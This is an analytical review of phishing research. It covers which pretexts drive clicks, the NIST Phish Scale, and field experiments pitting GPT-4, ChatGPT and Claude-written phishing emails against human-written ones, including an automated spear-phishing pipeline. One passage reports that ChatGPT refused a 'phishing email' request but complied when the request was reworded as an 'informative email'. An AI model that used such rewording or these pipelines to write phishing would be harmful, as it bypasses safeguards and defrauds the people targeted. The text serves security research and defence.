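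Other evidence suggests that many people overlook the address. In *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) analyzed the answers of 818 people who each classified 60 emails as phishing or genuine. An offer of a prize or help more than doubled the odds that people would recognize a phishing email, and a request for credentials or an urgent tone nearly doubled them. A mismatch between the real and claimed senders was a weaker predictor of which emails people caught. A slightly wrong address may therefore alert fewer people to an attack than a suspiciously good prize.

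People also click on links from strangers, and how often they do depends partly on how the message arrives. Schneier (2017), in *Spear Phishing Attacks*, published the abstract of an experiment by Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth. They sent more than 1,200 university students a link to party pictures, either by email or on Facebook. Both the sender and the pictures were made up. Of the students who received the email, 20% clicked the link, compared with 42.5% of those who received the Facebook message.

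The sender was invented in both cases, so this is a comparison of channels. The higher rate on Facebook could mean that students trusted messages there more, or that more of them saw the message. When Benenson and colleagues asked students why they had clicked, 34% said they were curious and 27% said the message fit what they were expecting. Another 16% thought they might know the sender.

### The story

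The largest differences between otherwise similar emails come from a test of anti-phishing training at a hospital system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied simulated phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 staff at UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. The ten emails all came from the template library of the security company Proofpoint. Staff received one a month, in an order that depended on their randomly assigned group. The hospital exempted the emails from its filters, and the click rates below are shares of the staff who received each one.

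| Story | Claimed sender | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| New vacation and sick leave policy | Human resources | 30.80% |
| New dress code | Human resources | 27.65% |
| Speeding ticket | Traffic enforcement | 18.60% |
| New building evacuation plan | Human resources | 10.33% |
| DocuSign document to review | Stranger with a financial-sounding address | 9.63% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | Unknown "Dr." | 9.20% |
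| Shared document on OneDrive | Stranger | 8.99% |
| Benefits enrollment | Human resources | 7.62% |
| Stolen password | IT support | 1.85% |
| Suspended Outlook account | IT security | 1.82% |

The vacation email got 17 times as many clicks per recipient as the one about a suspended account. Training can't explain this, because the gap was just as large among untrained staff (31.02% compared with 1.62%).

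Part of the difference between those two emails may be due to the sender, since one claimed to come from human resources and the other from IT. But click rates also ranged from 7.62% to 30.80% among the four emails that claimed to come from human resources. One about vacation policy had four times the click rate of one about benefits enrollment, although both offered news about what staff would get from their employer. The story is the most obvious difference between the emails, but they also varied in layout, length and the month they arrived, and Ho and colleagues didn't set out to explain the differences in click rates. Sending the same email with one sentence changed would be a cleaner test.

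Threats didn't reliably increase clicks. Both IT emails warned staff that they had lost or would lose access to their accounts, and almost nobody clicked. The vacation email, as Ho and colleagues describe it, simply announced a new policy.

The training is also relevant to spelling, because all four versions taught staff to watch for language errors, along with other signs such as unusual senders and threats. On average, the groups assigned to training had a click rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than the group without it, whereas choosing a different story changed the click rate by up to 29 points. The small effect of training is weak evidence about typos, because over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds and Ho and colleagues don't report how many mistakes the emails contained.

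A European holding company's monthly tests, reported in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, had a similar spread. The most successful of the 31 emails was a notification that someone had mentioned the recipient in Jira, a program for tracking work. It got an unsafe response from 36% of recipients, but went to only two of the 30 groups of employees. Among emails that went to at least 18 groups, which give a more reliable comparison, the rate of unsafe responses ranged from 0.6% for an encrypted Outlook message to 10.8% for a request to update personal information for human resources. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since employees received more training as the year went on.

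The same story can work well in one workplace and badly in another. A password reset email fooled 6.2% of the holding company's employees, which put it in the top third of that company's emails, while the two password and account warnings ranked last among the hospital's emails.

Fitting the story to the audience doesn't always clearly help. In *Phishing risks in a university student community*, Broadhurst, Skinner and colleagues (2020) sent 138 Australian students generic emails, such as a warning about a full mailbox, and others about their own university's exams and fees. The university emails fooled more students, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The sample was small, and all the students had agreed in advance to receive fake scams, which probably made them more careful.

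### The NIST Phish Scale

If an employer's click rate on simulated phishing emails falls from 15% to 5%, it may have trained its staff well, or it may have sent an email that was easier to detect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to help employers tell the difference. It combines two judgments to rate how hard a phishing email is to detect.

The first is the number of visible cues, such as spelling mistakes, suspicious links and odd formatting. The second is premise alignment, meaning how well the story fits the recipient's work and the emails they normally get. For example, a notice about a late chemical delivery would fit Dana Ortiz's job at the chemistry lab well. An email is hardest to detect when it has few cues and a story that fits.

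| Cues | Weak fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

The scale gives cues and story roughly equal weight. If an email has many mistakes and a weak story, either correcting the mistakes or improving the story could move it from easy to medium. These are predictions that need to be tested against real clicks.

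Rozema and Davis tested the scale at a US financial technology company. Members of the company's security staff used it to rate simulated phishing emails, and Rozema and Davis then sent one email to each of 12,511 employees. Click rates were 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. They describe the study as the first large validation of the scale.

The ratings they published for 18 of the emails make that conclusion doubtful. The easy emails had between 13 and 17 cues, and the hard ones had between 14 and 18. On average the hard emails had slightly more cues (15.4 compared with 14.9) and stories that fit slightly less well (2.1 compared with 2.4 on a three-point scale), although the difficulty scale requires hard emails to have fewer cues and a better fit. Five of the emails had 16 cues and the highest score for fit, yet two of them counted as easy, two as medium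 and one as hard. One of the easy ones was a notice that Gmail couldn't deliver a message, and the hard one was an invitation to a performance review. The email with the most cues, a vague alert about security vulnerabilities, also counted as hard despite having the lowest score for fit.

The labels predicted clicks, so the people who assigned them may have had a good sense of what would fool their colleagues. But the experiment can't show that emails with fewer cues get more clicks, because the hard emails didn't have fewer cues. Even a perfect test of the scale wouldn't isolate the effect of spelling, because the scale counts language errors together with bad links and strange formatting.

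Several of the hard emails used the kinds of workplace stories that did well at the hospital, such as performance reviews, healthcare forms and a mentoring program, although Rozema and Davis don't give click rates for each email. They doubt that the scale will stay useful as criminals adopt AI, because it relies on phishing having visible flaws.

### Why familiar messages pass

Singh and colleagues use instance-based learning theory, a psychological account of how people make decisions from experience, to explain why dull workplace emails do so well. When an email arrives, the reader remembers similar emails and how they turned out. If most of those were harmless, the new one seems harmless too, and the reader can reach that judgment without going through a list of warning signs.

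To test this, the researchers labeled 239 emails for six features, including urgency, offers, requests for credentials and mismatched links. A computer then grouped emails with similar features. One group contained all 53 genuine emails and a single phishing email. The researchers measured how far the other groups were from it and compared that distance with how often people had recognized the phishing. People caught 72% of the phishing emails in the group most similar to genuine email and 90% in the least similar group.

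The similarity here is mainly in what the emails ask for and how they ask. Singh and colleagues didn't include misspelling among the six features, but list it as something to add in future work. They therefore found the 18-point gap without measuring fluency, although the quality of the writing may also have differed between groups. The study measured judgments, so the gap in real clicks could be larger or smaller.

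The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST), which Hakim, Ebner and colleagues published in 2020, helps connect how suspicious people find an email to whether people click on it. Participants rate the suspiciousness of a mixture of phishing and safe emails. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Were you phished?*, an earlier study had measured how often some of the phishing emails got people to click. The PEST participants found the emails that had fooled at least one person less suspicious than those that had fooled nobody. They rated phishing emails as more suspicious than safe ones on average, but the ratings overlapped considerably. The phishing emails in that overlap are probably the most dangerous, because people who reject everything that looks that suspicious would also reject genuine email.

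Participants also rated an email as less suspicious when it followed a very suspicious one. This is a problem for laboratory studies of typos, since a clean email may benefit from appearing just after a badly written one. In a real inbox, it is more likely to follow an ordinary message from a colleague.

Researchers still disagree about how much people rely on memory versus specific warning signs. Mehrabi and Rajivan, in *Privileged Learning for Instance Representation in Cognitive Models of Phishing Decisions*, argue that growing evidence favors memory over a failure to notice cues as an explanation for phishing decisions. Bohil (2026), in *Surface vs semantic feature priority in phishing email judgments*, describes a continuing debate over whether people mainly notice an email's visible features or its meaning, such as whether the story is plausible.

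The memory account fits the hospital results quite well. Staff have seen many genuine announcements from human resources, and an email about vacation policy looks like another one. Warnings about stolen passwords are a standard example of phishing, so one may remind people of their last security course. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* cites De Bona and Paci, who found urgency and authority less effective than expected, probably because people had grown used to them.

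On this account, a typo should matter when it makes an email unlike the genuine ones the reader remembers. A reader who has never seen a mistake in a bank's emails might notice one immediately, but think nothing of a typo from a manager who types quickly on a phone. Nobody seems to have tested this by measuring real clicks.

### How large could the effect of errors be?

The emails at the hospital all came from one professional template library, so they were probably about equally fluent. If so, similarly well-written emails had click rates ranging from 2% to 31%.

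Nobody has measured the effect of errors on clicks directly, but it is possible to work out how large it would have to be to compete with this. Suppose that mistakes put off a share e of the people who would otherwise have clicked. Correcting the mistakes then multiplies the number of clicks by

1 / (1 − e)

If the mistakes put off half of these people, correcting the mistakes doubles the clicks. The mistakes would have to put off three-quarters of these people for corrections to match the fourfold difference between the two hospital emails about benefits and vacation, and 94% of them to match the 17-fold difference between the best and worst emails.

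The three flawed emails from Diaz and colleagues suggest that ordinary mistakes do far less damage than this. Even if the flaws put off every student who opened an email and didn't click, e was at most 17% for the festival prize, 51% for the PayPal bill and 54% for the IT warning. The true figures are probably much lower, because some students must have had other reasons not to click. However, these emails were mostly readable, and students at one university in 2018 may not be typical. An email as garbled as the crudest scams could put off a much larger share.

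An attacker whose suspended account email is badly written might therefore gain something from correcting it. If the mistakes had put off half of the people who would otherwise click, correcting them would have raised the click rate from 0.9% to 1.8%. Switching instead to a well-written email about vacation policy would have raised it to 31%.

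## Model-written templates against human-written templates

Changing an email's story can affect its click rate far more than correcting its grammar probably would. Language models can do both, so several research teams have compared whole emails written by a model with ones written by a person. In most of these tests, the model and the person each write one template, and the team sends each template to a large group.

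*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which emails written by humans deceived people more often than emails written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Later field tests used GPT-4 and the versions of ChatGPT available in 2023 and early 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the results are dated, but they can still show how much an email's success depends on whether a person or a model wrote it.

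### Human experts ahead in 2023

People won most clearly in an experiment by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, in *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, which appeared in 2024. They recruited 112 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities. The recruits expected targeted marketing emails and didn't know that anyone would track their clicks. Each received one of four emails, chosen at random, with an offer for Starbucks customers:

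- The control was a real phishing email that the researchers found online.
- GPT-4 wrote the second email. The prompt asked for a $25 gift card offer to students at a named university, in at most 150 words.
- The researchers wrote the third themselves, following a set of rules called the V-Triad.
- GPT-4 wrote the fourth, and the researchers used the V-Triad to refine the prompt and the design.

The V-Triad is a guide to writing deceptive messages, based on real examples. Its first part, credibility, means that the message looks legitimate, for instance because it uses a familiar brand. The second, compatibility, means that it makes sense for this person to receive this message now. The third, customizability, means that buttons, links and login prompts work the way the recipient expects.

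Heiding and colleagues reported each click rate as a range because they calculated it in two ways. The lower figure is the share of everyone in the group who clicked. The higher figure leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered a later survey, since they may not have been reading their email. The last column below shows an estimate of how many people remained after this exclusion, assuming each group began with 28.

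| Email | Clicked, all participants | Clicked, active participants | Active participants (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 28% | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% | 19 |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% | 24 |
| GPT-4 with V-Triad | 43% | 81% | 15 |

The higher figures are probably too high, because anyone who clicked counted as active, while people who saw through the email and then ignored the survey were excluded. This matters most for the combined method, where excluding almost half the group raised the click rate from 43% to 81%. Heiding and colleagues' conclusion that the combination did almost as well as the V-Triad alone, or better, holds only if inactive people are left out. Among all participants, the click rate was 26 percentage points higher for the V-Triad email, which people wrote without GPT-4.

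The groups were also small. GPT-4's lead over the control was about three people, which could easily be chance. The V-Triad email's lead over GPT-4 was about 11 people, which chance doesn't explain well.

However, better writing may not explain the difference either. The V-Triad email had the recipient's name, their university, a logo and a button for claiming the gift card, while GPT-4's email didn't name the university. The researchers also shortened the text and cleaned up the language when they applied the V-Triad, so fluency was one of many things that changed. The participants' explanations don't show which change mattered, because the features that persuaded some people made others suspicious. The free gift card, for example, attracted some participants but seemed too good to be true to others.

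All four click rates are too high to use as estimates for real attacks, because the recruits had agreed to receive marketing and those who didn't click got the same email again three days later. Each email also had a footer explaining that it came from a research study, which could have lowered the rates, but only one participant mentioned it.

The experiment also showed that ChatGPT's safeguards were weak at the time. ChatGPT refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "informative email". A marketer's gift card offer and a criminal's can have identical text, so a model has little evidence of the user's purpose unless the user reveals it.

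IBM's security testers had a narrower win over ChatGPT in 2023. IBM says it used a short series of prompts to have ChatGPT choose persuasion and marketing techniques, pick someone to impersonate and write the email. ChatGPT picked an internal human resources manager. IBM's team researched the target company and wrote an invitation to a staff survey, according to TechRepublic. SecurityWeek reported that each email went to 800 employees at the target, a healthcare company.

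The human-written email had a click rate of 14% and ChatGPT's had 11%, according to The Decoder's *AI generated phishing emails are closing in on human effectiveness*. If these are shares of the emails sent, the two got about 112 and 88 clicks. Two equally good emails would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the human team's email was better. Employees also reported ChatGPT's email as suspicious slightly more often.

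Stephanie Carruthers, who led the test, credited the human win to emotional intelligence, personalization and a more concise subject line. The personalization came from the IBM team's research on the company. ChatGPT had only a description of the industry, so the test can't show how it would have done with the same facts.

The difference in time was much larger. Carruthers said that her team usually needs about 16 hours to build a phishing email, whereas ChatGPT produced one in five minutes. In MediaPost's *Bad AI*, she says that the 16 hours exclude setting up the technical infrastructure. The five minutes exclude developing the prompts, since Help Net Security's *Humans are still better than AI at crafting phishing emails* reports that the team tried and refined various others first. But an attacker could reuse those prompts, so the time saved on later emails would still be large. The click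 rate was 14% for the human-written email and 11% for ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT's would get as many clicks if it were sent to 27% more people. An attacker with a long list of addresses could easily do that, but one who has already written to everyone at the target company could not.

### The same story from two authors

Bethany and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of wording. They worked with the security team at the University of Texas at San Antonio to send simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees, including student workers. They studied lateral phishing, in which an attacker takes over an account inside an organization and uses it to email other people there. The emails bypassed the university's filters.

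GPT-4 and a communications professional received identical prompts for three scenarios. In the first, a supervisor asks an employee to enter information about professional development. In the second, an email from an official university address invites staff to reserve glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse. In the third, a colleague the recipient doesn't know offers a remote job. The researchers then made small changes to the human emails to match GPT-4's in sender, topic, personalization and urgency, while trying to preserve each author's style.

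| Scenario | Author | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Human | 1,541 | 62.0% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Supervisor | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 61.7% | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse | Human | 1,591 | 36.1% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Eclipse | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 40.4% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Human | 1,520 | 54.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Job offer | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 47.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% |

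All percentages are shares of recipients. The two supervisor emails did almost equally well, and with this many recipients, their true click rates are unlikely to differ by much more than three percentage points. GPT-4's eclipse email got significantly more clicks than the human-written one, while the two job offers did not differ significantly in clicks.

Across all three scenarios, GPT-4's emails had a click rate of 12.2% and the professional's had a click rate of 10.9%. Bethany and colleagues mark this difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 is just below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. Their main conclusion, that GPT-4's emails were about as effective as the professional's, doesn't depend on the difference being significant.

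The extra clicks on GPT-4's eclipse email also seem to have been about as likely as the others to lead to data entry. Of the people who clicked on GPT-4's email, 41% went on to enter data, compared with 38% for the human-written one, so GPT-4's advantage lasted at least until the login form.

The open rates are harder to explain, because people decide whether to open an email mainly from the sender and the subject line, and the researchers had matched the senders. Significantly more people opened GPT-4's version of the eclipse email, but the professional's version of the job offer. The subject lines may have differed, since the researchers matched the topic but not necessarily the exact wording. Among people who opened the job offers, 10% clicked on GPT-4's and 8% on the professional's, which offset GPT-4's lower open rate.

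The author mattered much less than the scenario. The supervisor emails had 4.6 times the click rate of the job offers, while the largest difference between authors was a factor of about 1.6. The university's security team supplied the scenarios, basing them on attacks they had seen. GPT-4 therefore didn't have to work out which story would fool people, which is probably harder than writing the email.

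The matching also limited the test, because the researchers edited the human emails to resemble GPT-4's. If the professional had thought of a better way to create urgency or make the message personal, those edits could have removed it. The test shows that GPT-4 could word a given story as well as a professional, but not that it could plan an attack equally well.

Bethany and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data. Only 34 completed it, so their answers may not be typical. On a five-point scale, they agreed most strongly that an internal address had made them trust the email (4.77). Among the features of the message, relevance came next (4.35) and urgency was lower (3.43). Some said they had looked for typos and other errors before going ahead, which doesn't protect against emails written by a language model or a communications professional.

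GPT-4 did much worse against people in the Starbucks experiment than at this university. Both tests used the same model family, so the difference probably has more to do with their design. The Starbucks test gave the human email a name, a logo and a button that GPT-4's lacked, while the university test removed most such differences. The generic emails in a later experiment at a German university also fit this explanation. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, 4.1% of recipients clicked on the human version and 3.7% on the model's.

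### A survey invitation against an account warning

Researchers analyzed the results of 71,309 simulated phishing emails from 2024 at three companies in Central Europe: a hospitality business with fewer than 250 employees, a financial company with about 1,500 and a manufacturer with more than 30,000. About half the emails tested QR codes, which worked as well as ordinary buttons. The manufacturer had sent nearly all of the QR-code emails itself in January, and the researchers ran the other simulations in April and May. Of the emails without QR codes, 18,360 contained text by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

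The researchers gave the model material about each company from LinkedIn, press releases and, where available, employee reviews. ChatGPT had lacked this kind of company research in IBM's test. The model identified topics the company cared about and wrote an introduction to a staff survey on one of them. The researchers then added the company's and Microsoft's logos, images from press releases, a deadline and a button.

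The most natural baseline is an email the researchers designed themselves. It told employees that their account was blocked and they had to set up multi-factor authentication, an extra login step such as a code sent to a phone. Both emails led to a fake Microsoft login page.

| Company | Email | Sent | Visited the page | Entered credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitality | Account warning | 21 | 2 | 1 |
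| Hospitality | Model's survey | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Finance | Account warning | 567 | 12 (2.1%) | 9 (1.6%) |
| Finance | Model's survey | 589 | 125 (21.2%) | 59 (10.0%) |
| Manufacturing | Account warning | 17,751 | 936 (5.3%) | 531 (3.0%) |
| Manufacturing | Model's survey | 17,753 | 499 (2.8%) | 243 (1.4%) |

The percentages here are shares of emails sent. The researchers mostly used shares of emails read, which are higher. For example, 31.5% of finance employees who read the model's email visited the page.

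At the financial company, the model's email got ten times as many clicks per email sent as the account warning, but at the manufacturer it got about half as many. The hospitality company's groups are too small to support much of a conclusion. Combining the results from all three companies would make the model look worse than the human baseline, but only because the manufacturer received 97% of the survey emails.

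The model's writing ability was the same at each company, so the story and the audience are more likely explanations for the different results. The researchers suspected that the account warning failed at the financial company because employees there already used two-factor authentication and had no reason to set it up. The warning's 2.1% click rate is close to those of the two account warnings at UC San Diego Health, which also did badly. At the manufacturer, the researchers suggested that one survey topic had less appeal across a large multinational workforce. Employees might also have believed that the survey was real but not wanted to fill it in.

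The researchers didn't statistically compare the two emails because they differed in too many ways. One threatened the loss of an account, while the other offered an optional survey. Humans chose the pretext for both emails. The model's prompt specified a survey, the same kind of pretext IBM's human team had used the year before. So even the tenfold lead at the financial company doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was good at inventing pretexts.

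At the financial company, the model's email had a tenfold lead in clicks but only about a sixfold lead in passwords. Nine of the 12 people who clicked through from the account warning entered their credentials, compared with 59 of the 125 who clicked through from the model's survey. This makes sense, because someone who wants to unblock an account expects to log in, while someone answering a survey may not. Visitors from the survey were also less likely to enter credentials at the manufacturer, so the model's email was slightly further behind there in passwords than in clicks.

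Reporting rates were more consistent, with recipients at both companies reporting the survey less often than the account warning (31% against 43% at the financial company, and 9% against 17% at the manufacturer). An email that fewer people report can give an attacker more time, even if it gets fewer clicks. In IBM's test, employees reported the model's email slightly more often than the human one, which again suggests that the reaction depends on the particular email and not on whether a machine wrote it.

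### Changes over time

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, compared AI agents with its red team, professionals who imitate attackers to test defenses, several times between 2023 and 2025. The agents performed worse than the red team at first but outperformed it by the end.

Repeating the comparison within one company makes the trend easier to interpret than comparing IBM's test with the one in Texas, which involved different workplaces and stories. It still doesn't isolate the progress of language models, because Hoxhunt could also have improved its agent's instructions and tools over the two years. Hoxhunt also has a commercial interest in the result, since employers who worry about AI phishing are more likely to buy training.

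Headlines about such contests usually give the relative difference, which can sound dramatic even when few people fall for either email. If a red team's email fools 2% of recipients and an agent's fools 2.5%, the agent is 25% more effective but fools only one extra person in every 200. If the rates were 20% and 25%, the relative lead would be the same, but the agent would fool ten extra people in every 200. With the eclipse emails in Texas, GPT-4's version got 55% more clicks per recipient, a difference of 3.7 percentage points.

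A rise in AI-written attacks isn't evidence that they succeed more often, either. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) describes a later analysis in which Hoxhunt found a 14-fold increase in AI-generated phishing late in 2025. But attackers would have good reason to switch to AI even if its emails worked no better than their old ones, because it saves so much time.

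### Authorship and fluency

In each of these tests, the main human competitor could already write well.

| Test | Human author | Model | Main differences besides the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Researchers using the V-Triad | GPT-4 | Name, university, logo and button |
| IBM | Professional social engineers | ChatGPT | Story and research on the company |
| Bethany and colleagues | Communications professional | GPT-4 | Few |
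| Three European companies | Researchers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Story, urgency and research on the company |
| Hoxhunt | Professional red team | AI agents | Depends on the emails each side chose |

A professional's email has few mistakes to correct, so comparing it with a model's email can't show how much fluency affects clicks. GPT-4's tie with a communications professional is equally consistent with mistakes having no effect on clicks and with mistakes putting off most readers.

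The tests are also weaker evidence about authors in general than their thousands of recipients suggest. Sending two emails to enough people can show which email works better, but not which author usually writes better emails, because each author's next email might do much better or worse. At UC San Diego Health, for example, the click rates of the ten simulated emails had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points.

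Suppose that two equally good authors each write k emails, choosing their own stories, and that each author's click rates have a standard deviation of s. Even with unlimited recipients, the difference between the authors' average click rates would typically be about

s × √(2/k)

If s is ten points and each author writes one email, the typical chance difference is 14 points. IBM's three-point gap is well within that range. Reducing the typical chance difference to two points would take about 50 emails from each author. Using the same story in both emails of a pair, as Bethany and colleagues did, should make s much smaller, but they had only three pairs.

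Comparing model-written templates with human-written ones helps estimate uplift if the attacker resembles the human author. For someone who already writes like a communications professional, GPT-4 increased clicks little or not at all when the story was the same. It could still save that person time, and IBM's test suggests it saved a lot. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) later extended the question to fully automated spear phishing in a 101-person experiment. Automation could save more time there because spear phishing also requires research on the targets.

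The popular claim is about a different attacker, one who would send a badly written email without a model's help. The tests suggest how good that person's emails could become with a model, but calculating the uplift also requires knowing how well the badly written ones did. Only Heiding and colleagues included an ordinary criminal's email, and GPT-4's email got about three more clicks. But the two emails differed in their whole message, not just their language.

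## The 101-person study behind the 54 percent figure

The team behind the Starbucks test later ran an experiment in which AI had a much larger lead over ordinary scam email. An AI tool researched each target and wrote them a spear phishing email, and 54% of the recipients clicked the link, compared with 12% of a control group that received an edited piece of spam. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues first reported these figures in December 2024, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Their revised version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), appeared in Expert Systems with Applications. An email that people wrote for the experiment also had a click rate of 54%, although one news article about the study had the headline *AI phishing scams are now more effective than manmade ones*.

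### Recruits and emails

The researchers recruited 101 participants through flyers on and around university campuses and messages to university mailing lists. Each participant received a $5 gift card or had $5 donated to charity. In a sign-up survey, participants named their university and field. Just over half were in computing, life sciences or healthcare. The researchers told participants they would use this information to send targeted marketing emails but, as in the Starbucks test, did not tell them that clicks would be tracked.

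A spreadsheet function randomly assigned the participants to four groups. The emails had to get through ordinary spam filters. Each link led to a survey on why the person had clicked, and people who didn't click received similar questions about a week later.

| Group | Author | Offer | Facts about the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A spammer, with edits by the researchers | A research workshop for $320 | None beyond "Dear Researcher" |
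| Human expert | The researchers | Research assistant positions for students in any field | Name |
| Fully automated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Different for each person | A profile from the web |
| Automated with human edits | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two of the researchers | Different for each person | A profile from the web, checked by hand |

The control began as real spam from the researchers' own inboxes. Email programs blocked the early versions, so the researchers made the text less suspicious until every program they tried accepted it.

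The "human experts" were the researchers themselves, who wrote one email and sent it to everyone in the group. The email supposedly came from a researcher at a well-known university and included an application deadline. It followed the V-Triad and the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence.

For the other two groups, a tool running on GPT-4o searched the web for information about each participant, starting from their survey answers. It usually stopped after two to five sources, such as a personal or workplace website, and compiled a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues. Claude then used the profile to write an email. A sample addressed to one of the researchers mentioned their recent paper and invited them to collaborate on a related project. "Fully automated" means nobody worked on the individual emails, although people had built the tool and written its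 general instructions.

The team checked 51 profiles by hand, according to its own summary, *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*. They rated 88% (about 45) as accurate and useful. Another 8% (about four) described the right person but had little useful information, and 4% (about two) contained false information, which the published version attributes to the tool finding someone else. The survey answers helped, because a name, university and field usually identify one person. An attacker with only a list of addresses would probably get more profiles wrong, but one targeting a particular university department would already know most of these details.

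In the fourth group, two of the researchers could correct the profile or the email before the tool sent it. They corrected 8% of the profiles and changed the text of 48% of the emails. Three-quarters of the text changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two.

### The counts behind the percentages

The published version gives each click rate to one decimal place. For groups of about 25 people, only one set of counts fits these rates, and the group sizes add up to 101. The table also gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate, which is the range of true click rates reasonably compatible with the result. The intervals use the Wilson method, as the published error bars do.

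| Group | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 11.5% | 4% to 29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 53.8% | 35% to 71% |
| Automated with human edits | 14 of 25 | 56.0% | 37% to 73% |

The published text confirms that 13 of 24 people clicked. In one place it swaps the sizes of the two AI groups, but that must be a mistake, since no number of clicks among 25 people gives 53.8%.

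The gap in click rates between the automated emails and the control is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the gap is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 61 percentage points. The 2024 version reports that the AI emails did 350% better than the control, but only three people in the control group clicked. If two more had, the automated emails would have had 2.8 times the control's click rate instead of 4.7 times.

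The comparison with the human email is even less precise. The two click rates are almost identical, but the true rates could differ by about 26 points in either direction. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large effect, such as the difference between a good phishing email and poor spam. Telling a true click rate of 54% from one of 44% would take about 390 people in each group. The experiment shows that the AI emails and the expert email both worked well on these people, but it can't rule out that one was considerably better. The human edits took an average of 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email. The number of clicks was 14 with or without them, but the experiment can't rule out that they made a considerable difference.

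A formatting mistake adds to the uncertainty about the human email. The link should have covered only the words "list of available projects", but in 11 of the 24 copies it also covered the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Heiding and colleagues compare this with the 54% for the whole group, but that group includes the same 11 people. Among the 13 who received the email as intended, five (38%) clicked.

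Chance alone would produce a gap this large between two such small groups about 12% of the time, so the mistake may not have helped at all. If it did help, the reason may be that a large block of linked text is easier to notice and click. Heiding and colleagues also suggest that a visible mistake can make a message seem more human, and they propose testing whether deliberate typos have the same effect. At the least, an obvious flaw didn't stop a phishing email with an attractive offer from working, and only one participant mentioned it.

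### Why the control did worse

The human email beat the control by as much as the AI emails did, so an attacker didn't need AI to get from 12% to 54%. The attacker didn't need to tailor each message either, because the human email was a template in which only the recipient's name changed.

Fluency is an unlikely explanation too. The control email has one obvious grammatical error, "I hope this email find you well", but the rest is ordinary, readable English. Its offer was much worse. It asked the recipient to pay $320 for an eight-week evening course, while the human email offered mentoring and research experience. The course was also due to start on February 1, 2024, whereas the human email and the sample AI email had deadlines in mid-November 2024. If all four groups received their emails at about the same time, as the random assignment suggests, the control was advertising a course that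 had started nine months earlier, so even someone who believed the email would have had no reason to sign up.

The story, the apparent sender and the use of personal details all changed between the control and the AI emails, while the quality of the English changed relatively little. To separate these effects, the experiment would have needed at least two more groups, one with a template written by AI and one with emails that people had tailored to each recipient. Because all the human emails were templates and all the AI emails were tailored, the experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote an email from the effect of tailoring it. AI may have been worse than the researchers at choosing an offer and made up for it with personal details, or the opposite may be true.

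The participants' explanations suggest that the personal details did help. In both AI groups, about 40% of the people who answered the survey said that personalization had made them trust the email. About 20% said so in the human expert group, and nobody did in the control group. Heiding and colleagues grouped spelling, grammar and layout as "presentation", which people cited equally often as a reason to trust the AI emails and the human expert's. That makes sense if both were well written.

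Oddly, twice as many people credited personalization in the AI groups as in the human-email group, even though the click rates were the same. The offer in the human email may have been broad enough for most students and researchers to connect it with their own plans. One participant reported already applying to similar research programs. But these answers are weak evidence, because a 20-point difference between groups of this size is about five people, and people don't always know why they clicked. The researchers also sorted the answers into categories by discussing them together, and acknowledge that independent raters might have sorted them differently.

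The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, because the emails came from a domain the researchers had set up for the study.

In one respect, the experiment may understate AI's advantage over ordinary spam. Filters blocked several of the spam messages that the researchers considered for the control, but none of the AI emails. The researchers edited the control until it got through, so the results don't reflect this difference. A criminal who switched from old spam to AI-written email might get more emails delivered as well as more clicks. However, filters had rejected some of the spam because people had already reported its text or links, and a person could avoid that by writing a new message.

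Filters that use language models could reduce this advantage. Heiding and colleagues had two models rate how suspicious various emails were, and counted a score of at least 50 out of 100 as a detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected all 51 of the AI emails from the experiment, while GPT-4o detected only 15% of them. Even a 1% false alarm rate would annoy people in most offices, and the test was too small to rule out a much higher one. Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 18%.

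### People who expected tailored email

The participants had agreed to receive targeted emails and had just told the researchers what they worked on, so they had reason to expect a message about their field. They had also volunteered for research, so they may have been unusually open to an invitation from a research group.

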